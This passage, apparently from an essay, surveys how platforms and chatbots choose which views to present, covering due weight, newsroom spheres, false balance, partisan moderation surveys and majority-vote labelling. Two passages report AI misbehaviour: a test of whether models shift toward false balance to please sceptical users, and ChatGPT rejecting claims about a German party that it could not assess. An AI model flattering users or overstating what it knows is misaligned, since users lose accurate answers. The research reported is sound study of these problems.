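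Equal standing is a poor test for factual claims. A flat-earther may respect his neighbours' rights and accept every election result, so his view passes. Some public reason liberals, who think a state must justify its policies in terms all reasonable citizens could accept, would combine the two tests by applying the epistemic criterion only within the limits of what those citizens accept. If enough fair-minded parents rejected evolution, a school might then have to teach it as an open question. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that this approach either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them.

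Abortion is difficult for a different reason, which is that either side could use the criterion to exclude the other. Many opponents think a fetus has the same standing as anyone else, and many supporters think a woman lacks equal standing if the state controls her pregnancy. Rawls wrote in a footnote that any reasonable balance of political values would give women a right to abortion in the first three months, which would have put much Catholic teaching outside the range. He later explained that he had meant this as an opinion, not an argument.

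A platform might exclude only views that deny people's equal standing, while including disagreements about who has it. It would then have to tell the two apart, because a bigot can say that he is disagreeing about who has equal standing. To do this, the platform must judge that informed people can disagree about the status of a fetus but not, in the same way, about the status of an adult who belongs to a religious minority. The equal standing criterion therefore depends on the epistemic one. It also leaves borderline cases, since people disagree about whether prisoners, sixteen-year-olds and resident foreigners should vote.

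Stray is wary of excluding even repugnant views. He thinks fairness rests on the equal dignity of the people who hold opinions, not on the merit of the opinions. He also draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants citizens to see opponents as adversaries to compete with rather than enemies to destroy. Stray argues that if a democracy shuts out a radical faction, the conflict behind it remains and may turn into a contest of brute power.

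Stray's appeal to dignity is a good argument for letting the faction's supporters vote, organise and complain about their lives. It is a weaker argument for including their proposal in a list of policy options, because the proposal denies other people that dignity. A chatbot can also describe a view without presenting it as an option. A student who asks why politicians in the American South kept Black citizens from voting needs an accurate account of what those politicians believed, but their belief doesn't belong among the suggestions if she asks how her county should run its next election.

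### Prominence in reliable sources

Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy requires an article to represent, fairly and in proportion, all the significant views "published by reliable sources". A view's "due weight" depends on its prominence in those sources, not on how many editors or members of the public believe it. The article on the earth therefore doesn't discuss modern flat-earthers, who have a separate article.

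*Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) takes this policy as a model for chatbots. It recommends that a chatbot asked "Should abortion be legal?" acknowledge the disagreement and present the main viewpoints. Refusing to answer makes the chatbot less useful and can erase topics that matter to people, while matching the answer to the user's own position risks creating an echo chamber.

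Due weight has a practical advantage over the epistemic criterion, because editors who disagree about an issue can still check what a newspaper published. But they have to agree on which newspapers count. In 2017, after a long argument, English Wikipedia's editors decided that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable and that articles should mostly stop citing it. The problem is worse on moral questions. People who write for journals and serious newspapers are better educated than the public and often have different values, so a view that is common among churchgoers or manual workers may have little weight in the sources.

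The policy also makes Wikipedia slow to change by design. An editor who followed it correctly in January 2021 would have given the laboratory hypothesis little room, because most reliable sources did, and would have given it more by the summer. Such a delay is acceptable in an encyclopaedia but harder to justify on a platform that removes posts, because the platform may silence people who could have corrected the sources.

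### What politicians say

Hess and McAvoy prefer a "politically authentic" criterion. They want schools to prepare students for the debates that will affect them, even when some of the positions are irrational. A citizen whose legislature may pass a foolish law needs to hear the arguments for it, if only to answer them.

Meta used a similar criterion when it rewrote its speech rules in January 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that they were removing restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender identity. They thought it was wrong to stop people from saying on Facebook what they could say "on TV or the floor of Congress". FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, called the change promising.

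The tracked changes in Meta's *Hateful Conduct* show that Meta deleted its rules against saying that one hates or does not respect people of a particular race, religion or sex, and against calling one such group inferior to another. Meta now lets users argue that women should not serve as soldiers, police officers or teachers. Users may also call people mentally ill on the basis of their gender or sexual orientation, an exception that Meta justifies by pointing to "political and religious discourse". Meta also deleted a rule against blaming the coronavirus on a protected group. That rule would have applied to a post that held Chinese people responsible for the virus, but not to one about an accident in a Wuhan laboratory.

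The criterion spares a company from judging the merits of a view because it leaves that decision to politicians, some of whom say false or cruel things. Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Content Moderation Changes are Going to Have a Real World Impact* cites the false claims by Donald Trump and JD Vance that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating dogs and cats. Dozens of bomb threats followed. Trump had made the claim in a televised debate, so it would pass any test based only on what people say on television.

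Meta did not apply its principle consistently, and was probably right not to. Its rules still prohibit "political exclusion", which includes calls to deny people political rights because of their race, religion or another protected characteristic. A senator could propose on television or in Congress that Muslims lose the vote, but a user who endorsed the idea on Facebook would break the rules. Meta therefore combines the political criterion with a minimum requirement of equal standing, though this requirement doesn't cover a call to take the vote from socialists or prisoners.

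Most of Facebook's users also live outside the United States, where politicians disagree about different issues. Malta's two main parties, for example, have both long opposed legalising abortion. The case for legal abortion might not qualify under a Maltese version of the criterion, although it would under an American one. Zuckerberg and Kaplan did not explain why Congress should set the range for people in Malta.

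### Where newsrooms draw the line

Editors and reporters seldom apply any of these criteria openly. Daniel Hallin, an American media scholar, described what they do instead in *The Uncensored War* (1986), a book about reporting on Vietnam. He divided political views into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists take a view for granted and feel no need to present the other side. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, they try to be balanced. In the sphere of deviance, they ignore a view or expose it as unacceptable. Even under the Fairness Doctrine, American regulators did not require stations to give time to communists.

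Hallin's spheres describe where journalists put a view, which doesn't settle where they should put it. American newsrooms treat a flat earth as deviant and abortion as a legitimate controversy, and in 2021 they moved the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory from deviance to legitimate controversy. The press critic Jay Rosen points out in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009) that such moves usually happen without an announcement. Journalists don't think of them as political decisions, so they can't defend them when readers complain. Rosen's main example is the invasion of Iraq. He thinks reporters wrongly treated President Bush's case for war as a consensus and its opponents as deviant, though a columnist who otherwise liked his account of the spheres disputed that example.

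Rosen blames this partly on political reporters, who judge what everybody agrees on by listening to professional politicians in Washington, whose consensus may not be the country's. He expected the internet to weaken journalists' control, because people the press had treated as cranks could now find one another and discover how many of them there were. Hallin replied that nobody really knew whether online opinion was closer to public opinion than the mainstream media were. He also cited Tocqueville's observation that public opinion itself is often the greatest barrier to free thought in America.

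*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems judge values in different languages, uses written instructions rather than a journalist's instinct to sort each issue into "consensus" or "pluralism", either worldwide or within a region. An issue belongs under consensus if it has a broadly established legal foundation, scientific conclusion or ethical convention. The merits of different political systems, for example, belong under pluralism.

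Written instructions are an improvement because people can read them and object. One objection is that the scheme lists "locally enacted and effective written laws" as an example of regional consensus. In a country that bans abortion, the ban would count as a consensus even if thousands of people marched against it. The scheme also lists the protection of basic human rights as a global consensus, but governments sometimes violate those rights by law. In 2015 Myanmar cancelled the identity cards that had allowed many members of its Rohingya minority to vote. On a literal reading, that decision would be both part of a regional consensus and a breach of a global one.

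### How software finds the sides

Whatever the criterion, a system that serves millions of people needs a way to find out which positions exist. Companies can ask people, but the answers depend partly on how the question is asked. When Gallup asked Americans in 2024 whether they were "pro-choice" or "pro-life", 54 per cent chose the first label and 41 per cent the second, which suggests two sides. When it offered three options, half said that abortion should be legal only under certain circumstances, while smaller groups said it should always be legal or always be illegal.

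Surveys also tend to include too few members of small groups to measure their views precisely. A poll of 1,000 people will include about ten members of a minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population. If five of the ten say that an answer represents them fairly, the true figure for the whole minority could easily be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. To get a more precise estimate, a company would have to deliberately recruit more members of the group, which it will do only if it already knows that the group is worth asking.

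Other systems infer the sides from behaviour, and Stray gives two examples. On Pol.is, a platform for public consultations, people vote on short statements and the software clusters those who vote alike. X's Community Notes lets users rate one another's corrections to posts. Its software places every rater and note on a scale and adjusts their positions to predict the ratings as well as possible. Raters who end up far apart count as being on different sides, although nobody has labelled them left or right.

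Clustering methods can discover a division that no pollster thought to ask about. But they are designed to reduce total error across all participants, and a small group contributes little to that total. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a consultation on abortion. Of these, 480 want it to be legal, 470 want it banned, and 50 are disability campaigners who want it to be legal but object to abortions chosen because the fetus has a disability. Software set to find two clusters will probably group the campaigners with the 480 people they mostly agree with.

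Suppose a chatbot's answer leaves out the campaigners' objection. If 90 per cent of the 480 think the answer represents them fairly and none of the 50 do, the cluster's approval rate is 432 out of 530, or about 82 per cent, and the company would think that side was satisfied. If the software had found three clusters, the company would see one group at 90 per cent and another at zero.

Separating the campaigners creates a different problem. Stray's own standard, maximum equal approval, counts every group equally whatever its size, which he considers an advantage for minorities. In the example, each campaigner would count for nearly ten times as much as each member of the largest group. A minority therefore has either almost no influence or a great deal, depending on how many clusters an engineer told the software to find. As in the example of the six candidates, treating groups equally gives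 different results from treating individuals equally. Activists would also have a reason to present themselves as a separate camp.

Stray thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five groups when testing whether an answer is fair. He accepts that minorities need representation, but not every minority in every answer, and says people still have to develop fair methods for choosing which to include. Three to five groups may be enough for much of American politics, but in the Netherlands fifteen parties won seats in parliament in 2025. The three largest held 74 of the 150 seats and the five largest held 112, so a chatbot that considered only those five would ignore parties with about a quarter of the seats. Placing all fifteen on a left-right scale wouldn't help much either, because they include a strict Calvinist party and an animal-rights party whose main concerns have little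 to do with left and right.

The problem is smaller when a user asks about a single issue. Stray notes that the sides depend on the issue, and fifteen parties may have only three or four positions on whether farmers should keep fewer cattle. A chatbot could describe those positions and name the parties that hold each. It can't do the same if a Dutch voter asks what the election is about, since the parties disagree about that too.

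## Disputes about facts, disputes about values, and disputes that are both

Once a system has a list of views, it has to decide whether to treat any of them as correct. A common proposal is that it should be accurate about facts and balanced about values. If someone asks whether the earth is flat, a chatbot should say no. If someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain what different people think.

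Both examples come from OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses consensus as the test instead, so it calls for several perspectives on an open factual question, such as where a virus came from, but not on a settled moral one, such as whether slavery was wrong. Because OpenAI makes an exception for slavery and genocide, the two rules agree on most cases.

The proposal is attractive because evidence can show that a person is wrong about the shape of the earth, while a software company has no special authority on how people should live. But somebody has to sort questions into the two kinds, and most political questions contain both. One of OpenAI's examples is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The model answer presents two sides: higher taxes can raise significant revenue for public services and so help people on lower incomes, but they may discourage investment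 or drive capital abroad. Most of these points are predictions that economists can test, and only the remarks about fairness concern values. A chatbot that balanced everything in this answer might give a weak prediction as much room as a well-supported one, but if it only checked the predictions, it would leave out much of why people care who pays.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Suppose a resident posts that her town's tap water is unsafe and that the council has callously covered this up. A laboratory can measure the lead in the water. "Callously" is harder to classify because it both condemns and describes the council. A council that published every test result within a day would not be callous, however much she disliked it. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", a term that Bernard Williams made popular in the 1980s. "Good" and "wrong" are "thin" because they convey little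 about what a thing is like.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used thick concepts in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) to attack the idea that every statement divides neatly into a factual part and an evaluative part. His main example was "cruel". The philosopher R. M. Hare had thought that such words combine a description with a separate act of condemning. Putnam argued that the description can't be "causing deep suffering", because surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics without being cruel, and someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent is cruel even if the victim never feels pain. He thought a person has to understand the point of condemning cruelty to recognise new cases of it.

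Platforms' rules are full of thick concepts. A company can try Hare's method on "hateful" by writing a list of slurs and prohibited comparisons, such as comparing people to vermin. The list will catch a comedian who uses a slur about his own group and miss a newly invented insult. To fix the list, the company has to think about what is wrong with hateful speech.

The term "misleading" raises a similar problem, although it sounds more factual. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023) asked Americans to rate news articles. One headline said that Republicans had removed the only polling place from a mostly Hispanic city in Kansas. The article explained that the polling place had moved outside the city centre, far from any bus stop. Readers would be wrong to conclude that the city's residents had nowhere to vote, but right to conclude that voting had become harder for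 people without cars. Researchers could find out how many readers draw each conclusion, but not how much the mistaken one matters. On average, raters gave the article 2.9 on a scale from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7, and 45 per cent wanted platforms to attach a warning to it.

The distinction between facts and values can survive these examples. Putnam accepted that it was useful for some purposes, but he objected to treating it as a division between all possible statements, and to the conclusion that people cannot reason about values. Even if nobody can separate the factual and evaluative parts of the word "callous", people can still ask separately how much lead is in the water, when officials saw the results, and whether the council's delay deserves condemnation. Residents who disagree about the last question can agree about the other two. The philosopher David Hume's older argument also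 still applies, because no list of measurements entails what anybody ought to do without a premise about what matters.

Some philosophers go further and defend a version of Hare's view. Pekka Väyrynen argues in *The Lewd, the Rude, and the Nasty* (2013) that thick words typically suggest an evaluation without having it as part of their meaning. Someone can understand which shows people call lewd and still deny that anything is wrong with them. This is more convincing for "lewd" than for "cruel", but a moderator doesn't have to settle the matter. She can check the lead level and the dates, then admit that calling the council callous is a judgement residents may disagree about. The proposal works better if she applies it to each question a post raises than if she tries to classify the whole post as fact or opinion.

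### How much evidence is enough

Even the question about lead may involve values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner observed that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He thought this decision should depend on "how serious a mistake would be", so people should demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Since the seriousness of a mistake is a matter of value, he concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

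A moderator who removes false posts faces the same problem. Let p be the probability that a post is false, L the harm of leaving it up if it is false, and R the harm of removing it if it is true. If she wants to minimise expected harm, she should remove the post when

p × L > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R / (R + L)

Suppose fact-checkers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the claim about the water is false. One moderator thinks removing a true warning about lead would be nine times as bad as leaving up a false one. She would therefore remove the post only if the chance that it was false were above 90 per cent, so she leaves it up. Another worries more about panic and thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. His threshold is 50 per cent, so he removes it. They agree about the evidence, and both would say they were only enforcing a rule against falsehoods. For a post that recommends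 drinking bleach as a cure, they might both think leaving up a false claim is nine times as bad as removing a true one, and remove the post unless they were at least 90 per cent sure it was true.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 per cent has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, so the question of how much evidence is enough still arises. Jeffrey answered that being 80 per cent confident in something is different from accepting the claim that its probability is 80 per cent. That seems right, since a gambler can have a degree of confidence in a horse without holding any theory about it. But somebody still has to decide how carefully to test a hypothesis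 before reporting its probability, and that decision should depend on what is at stake.

Jeffrey's advice is easier for a chatbot to follow than for a moderator. A chatbot can tell the resident that contamination looks unlikely but that the tests can't rule it out. A moderator can add a label or demote the post, but if the rule is to remove false posts, she has to choose a cut-off.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science who accepts much of Rudner's argument, offers a more useful way to limit it. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she argues that values may influence how much evidence people require but may not take the place of evidence. The danger of drinking bleach is a reason to act on less evidence, but not a reason to think the claim about a cure is false. A platform could follow this principle by publishing its estimate of whether a claim is true separately from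 the threshold it uses to remove claims of that type. The resident could then tell whether she disagreed with the company about the water or about how harmful a mistake would be.

### When balance misrepresents the evidence

If people can separate factual questions from questions of value, balance can be a mistake on the factual ones. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, provides the best-known evidence of false balance. The study sampled 636 articles on global warming from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* between 1988 and 2002, and examined those that dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

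About 53 per cent of these articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35 per cent reported both views but emphasised the human contribution. The rest were split almost evenly between presenting only the human contribution and emphasising doubts about it. By 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, had concluded that most of the warming over the previous fifty years was probably due to greenhouse gases. Reporters who followed their profession's rule of quoting both sides were therefore fair to the speakers but gave readers the wrong idea of the evidence.

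Readers find it hard to correct for this. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, some people saw figures showing how many experts took each side of an issue, and others saw the same figures along with a comment from an expert on each side. Where experts mostly agreed, people who also read the comments thought there was less agreement than people who saw only the figures.

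Newspapers later improved. A follow-up study that Maxwell Boykoff co-wrote in 2021 found that about nine in ten articles in newspapers from five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019 accurately represented the human contribution to global warming. A charge of false balance is justified only if the question is settled, and people who thought the origin of COVID-19 was settled in early 2021 were premature. The charge also applies only to the settled part of a dispute. A chatbot that presented one view on carbon taxes because scientists agree about the cause of global warming would be treating a question about costs, fairness and future generations as a settled scientific question.

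#### Chatbots and sceptical users

Unlike newspapers, chatbots might produce false balance because they tend to tell users what they want to hear. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether versions of three open models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, would retreat from the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution when a user expressed doubt. The same question came from a user who was neutral, concerned about the issue, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon collected 135,000 answers and counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or presented the two sides as equally credible.

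None of the models drifted towards false balance. On climate change, Llama used phrases asserting the consensus nearly three times as often when the user was strongly sceptical. Another AI model compared pairs of Llama's answers and judged the one given to the sceptic more assertive 64 per cent of the time. Qwen also asserted the consensus more often, but in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed.

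Llama rebutted myths about climate change more firmly when a sceptical user repeated them than when a neutral user did, but it rebutted myths about vaccines slightly less firmly for sceptical users. Qwen did not show this reversal. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, Llama became firmer in correcting myths but less firm in stating basic facts, though Cheon tested only a modest number of these conversations.

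Cheon also looked for signs of the user's scepticism in the models' internal activity. A simple classifier could tell neutral from strongly sceptical prompts perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but only 72 per cent of the time in Mistral. Cheon infers that Mistral's responses held steady mostly because the model did not detect the doubt. In the longer conversations, Mistral eventually reacted by asserting the consensus more.

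These results are mildly reassuring, but all three models are small and much weaker than the chatbots most people now use. Counting phrases is also a crude measure, because an answer can create false balance without any of the usual ones, for example by describing a fringe study at length and a large body of research in one sentence.

### Agreeing that a claim is false and disagreeing about removing it

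The proposal to be accurate about facts might seem to settle at least one question for moderators, which is what to do with a claim that everyone accepts is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested this on 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. They distinguished three reasons why the two parties might disagree about removing misinformation:

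- a fact gap, where they disagree about which claims are false
- party promotion, where people want to keep falsehoods that help their own side
- a preference gap, where they disagree about whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all, whichever side benefits

Each person saw two headlines, one that suited their party and one that suited the other. The researchers drew them from a set of 18 that the fact-checking website Snopes had rated false. They told people that fact-checkers had established that the headlines were false. One headline in the set claimed that President Biden had violated his own mask mandate hours after signing it.

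| Response to a headline labelled false | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Appel and colleagues showed each person one headline that suited Democrats and one that suited Republicans, so they could separate party promotion from the preference gap. Republicans wanted to remove about 34 per cent of each kind. Democrats wanted to remove 75 per cent of the headlines that suited Republicans and 64 per cent of those that suited their own party. That 11-point difference looks like party promotion. The preference gap was much larger, since Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to favour removal even when the headlines suited their own side.

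The label did not eliminate the fact gap. People still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and members of both parties were more likely to believe the ones that suited them. Appel and colleagues therefore ran three further checks. First, among people who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Second, the result was much the same for the eight headlines that both parties had found inaccurate to a similar degree. Third, they estimated how much of each effect came from beliefs about accuracy. These beliefs explained hardly any of the preference gap but about 62 per cent of Democrats' party promotion, which leaves roughly four percentage points for a simple wish to protect their own side.

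Each check has a weakness. Republicans who accept a fact-checker's verdict may differ from other Republicans in ways the survey didn't measure. Another check uses only eight headlines. The last calculation assumes that nothing else affects both whether people believe a headline and whether they want it removed, although the researchers found that their conclusions would hold under fairly large violations of this assumption. Since the three checks have different weaknesses but similar results, the preference gap is probably real.

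The difference between Republicans and Democrats over removal may not reflect a lasting difference in values. Republicans may have picked up their opposition from politicians, since leading Republicans had been describing moderation as censorship for several years. Appel and colleagues mention a 2009 study in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. Republicans may also oppose removal because they expect platforms to apply it mainly to their side, which would be a reasonable suspicion for any group whose members share more false claims. The survey covered only political headlines that attacked the other party, in one country and one year, and nobody's answer led to the removal of a real post.

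#### Harm counts for more than the degree of falsehood

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, tested which details of a case mattered to people. In late 2021 they gave 2,564 Americans 16 invented cases each, covering Holocaust denial, election denial, opposition to vaccines and climate change denial. The cases varied in who had posted the claim, how many followers the account had, whether it had posted such claims before, whether the claim was misleading or completely false, and what happened as a result.

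People chose to remove posts in most cases, from 58 per cent for climate change denial to 71 per cent for Holocaust denial. Changing the consequences from none to severe, such as deaths at a violent demonstration, raised the probability of removing the post by 9 percentage points and the probability of suspending the account by 19. A repeated offence raised these probabilities by 4 and 17 points. It made little difference whether the claim was misleading or completely false, or which party the person who posted it belonged to.

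A platform that moderated only on accuracy would therefore ignore much of what people care about. But moderating by harm would require predicting it, and Kozyreva and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified this by stating that a post had led to a particular outcome. A real moderator who reads a false claim about an election does not know whether a riot will follow. She has to estimate the chance and judge how much risk justifies silencing someone.

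Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts on every topic, probably in part because they were more likely to believe some of the false claims. Only 32 per cent of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump, compared with 84 per cent of Democrats. But the difference in willingness to remove posts remained when Kozyreva and colleagues looked only at people with accurate beliefs. Holocaust denial is the clearest case. Only about 5 per cent of people in either party disputed that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, and Holocaust denial was the one topic on which most Republicans chose removal. Yet the parties still differed by about 30 points on whether to remove the posts, as Appel and colleagues point out.

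Kozyreva and colleagues also asked people to choose between protecting free expression and preventing the spread of disinformation. 64 per cent of Republicans chose free expression, while 66 per cent of Democrats chose preventing disinformation. Value pluralists would expect this conflict. Both sides can recognise both values and still rank them differently in a particular case, and fact-checking cannot settle which ranking is right.

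#### Raters who look for evidence first

Atreja and colleagues used a different procedure and got a different result. They paid 500 people to rate 368 articles and required them to search for evidence and link to it before rating each one. Every article got 18 ratings from liberals, 18 from conservatives and 18 from others. Liberals and conservatives wanted platforms to act on about the same number of articles. Liberals favoured removal in 14 per cent of their ratings and a warning in 37 per cent, compared with 12 and 36 per cent for conservatives, and the differences were not statistically significant.

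Conservatives and liberals did disagree about which articles deserved action, and each group wanted more action against sources that leaned the other way. Their preferences had a correlation of more than 0.9 for sources without a known political leaning, but only 0.55 for removing articles from liberal sources. So this study found almost no preference gap and some sign of either party promotion or a fact gap, while Appel and colleagues found a large preference gap and little party promotion.

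Looking for evidence may have brought the two sides together, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Atreja and colleagues' raters were online workers who had passed a quiz, not a representative sample. Many of the articles they rated were accurate, so there was often nothing to remove, whereas everyone in the other survey judged a headline that fact-checkers had called false. People who agree about ordinary articles might still disagree about the clearest falsehoods.

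Atreja and colleagues also asked people separately how misleading an article was and how much harm would result if people were misinformed about its topic. The average answers to these two questions predicted fairly well which actions a majority would support. A platform could likewise ask separate questions about a post's accuracy and about what is at stake. This would show people where they disagreed, though it wouldn't make the decision neutral.

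### Training a model on truth and measuring its politics

The proposal assumes that a system can become more accurate without taking a side on values. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers studied reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training so that it learns to produce answers that score well. Several existing reward models, trained on people's preferences between answers, gave higher scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. The researchers wanted to know whether a reward model trained only on facts would do the same.

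They used four sets of true and false statements, one each from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods generated by AI models. After removing the little explicitly political content they could find, they trained models of three sizes on each set and had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for stricter regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one calls for less regulation to promote innovation and growth. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The difference was usually larger in larger models.

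Fulay and colleagues looked for the cause of this lean but left the question unresolved. Political content made up about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others, and the lean still appeared after they removed it. They also considered whether style was the cause. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained "not" more often, for example, a model might learn to give both lower scores. To test this, they trained a very simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the AI-generated facts, so style may explain the lean there, but it showed no similar lean on the other three datasets.

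*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that we should expect these models to lean left. Denial of climate change and of the benefits of vaccines is more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict the far right more often. Hagendorff adds that companies train models to be harmless, which in practice means avoiding prejudice and exclusion, and that the left cares more about these aims. He concludes that critics who want to remove the lean are in effect arguing against honesty and harmlessness.

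His point about honesty is sound. If one party makes more false claims about climate change, a chatbot that corrects them all will correct that party more often without being biased. But this doesn't explain Fulay and colleagues' results very well. Among the models trained on facts, the leftward lean was strongest on labour unions, and on climate change it was not significantly stronger than the models' general lean. On the death penalty and taxes, these models leaned right. Many of the paired statements in the test also concern values. One pair sets equal rights for gay people against the view that marriage should be only between a man and a woman, and no answer to a science question settles which is right. A model that had learned only to recognise truth should not favour either statement, so these models had probably learned something else as well.

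Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness supports the other side of the proposal. He acknowledges that conservatives may put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that companies' instructions to their models leave these values out. He thinks neutrality is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would imply indifference to harm. But a conservative who values authority can still care about harm while weighing it against other values, and people who want balance on values want chatbots to take that weighing seriously.

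The question matters in practice because some customers, including the US government, want the AI models they buy to be both truthful and neutral. Fulay and colleagues' study is limited evidence that the two goals conflict, because an AI model wrote the political statements, most of the issues were American, and the researchers tested only reward models, not finished chatbots.

Later research has confirmed that many models lean left, but not that truthfulness is the cause. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave models a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The models agreed more with left-leaning parties, and the effect was stronger in larger models, as Fulay and colleagues had found. Larger models usually know more facts, but they also differ from smaller ones in other ways. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*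 (2025) found that models' political behaviour correlates strongly with the political content of their training text, which suggests a simpler explanation, that models pick up their lean from that text. The paper left the relationship between political stance and factual accuracy to future research.

Measuring the lean is also difficult. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave a well-known political questionnaire to eight models in 14 languages, varying the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Most models scored as left-libertarian on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. A small shift after training on facts could therefore partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions.

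A questionnaire about opinions only indirectly tests whether a model's accuracy disadvantages one side. A better test would check whether the model rejects false claims about every party and accepts true ones. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) comes closer to such a test because it uses factual questions about German parties. ChatGPT rejected a disproportionate number of statements about the far-right party Alternative for Germany, even where it lacked the knowledge to judge them. Hagendorff's defence doesn't cover that behaviour, because a model that rejects a claim it can't assess is not being honest about what it knows.

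## Whose judgement an automated moderator learns

Fulay and colleagues trained their models on true and false statements. A company that wants software to remove hateful comments can't do the same, because no reference book lists which comments are hateful. It can collect people's judgements and train a classifier to predict them, or write a policy for a language model to apply. Either way, somebody has to decide how nasty a comment must be to count as hate.

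### Training on labels

To train a classifier, a company pays people to label thousands of comments as hateful or not. Several people usually label each comment, and the company treats the majority's answer as correct. It then adjusts the classifier to match those answers as closely as possible. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, point out that even if the company trains on every label instead, the classifier still tends to learn the largest group's answers, because matching them reduces the total error most.

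A majority vote is a sensible way to correct a labeller who misread a comment. But it also settles disputes about values, and the finished dataset contains no sign that it has done so. Suppose 80 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B call a certain comment hateful. If one-fifth of a large pool of labellers belong to A and the rest to B, the share who call it hateful is

(0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40

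The majority label is "not hateful", and a classifier that learns from such labels will tend to keep similar comments. If the pool is half A and half B, the share is

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55

The classifier will now tend to remove them, even though no labeller has changed their mind and the company hasn't changed its rules. The label flips once A makes up more than 40 per cent of the pool, so a recruiter who hires whoever answers an advertisement can unintentionally set a platform's standard for hate.

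The first pool may match the population, while the second gives the two groups equal weight. Neither is neutral by default, so the company has to choose between them, as the editor did in the lottery for six candidates.

Most datasets also use only a few labellers per comment, so the label depends partly on chance. A majority of three people drawn at random from the first pool would still call the comment hateful about 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent for three people from the second pool.

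*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines how often majority votes hide disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half of the training posts. For 43 per cent of the disputed posts in the test set, all three chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they agreed that the post was offensive but not that it was bad enough to count as hate speech.

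A classifier that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on the majority labels matched those labels on 80 per cent of the unanimous posts but only 58 per cent of the disputed ones. When labellers split two to one, a labeller picked at random matches the majority only 67 per cent of the time, so the lower figure is less of a failure than it sounds. The classifier's confidence is more worrying, because it still averaged 71 per cent when the classifier was wrong about posts on the line between offensive and hateful. A moderator who saw that score would have no reason to suspect that the labellers had disagreed.

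### What labellers believe

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) was an early study of which differences between labellers matter. The researchers asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and then answer questions about their beliefs. Some posts were prejudiced against Black people, some contained swearing, and some were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans.

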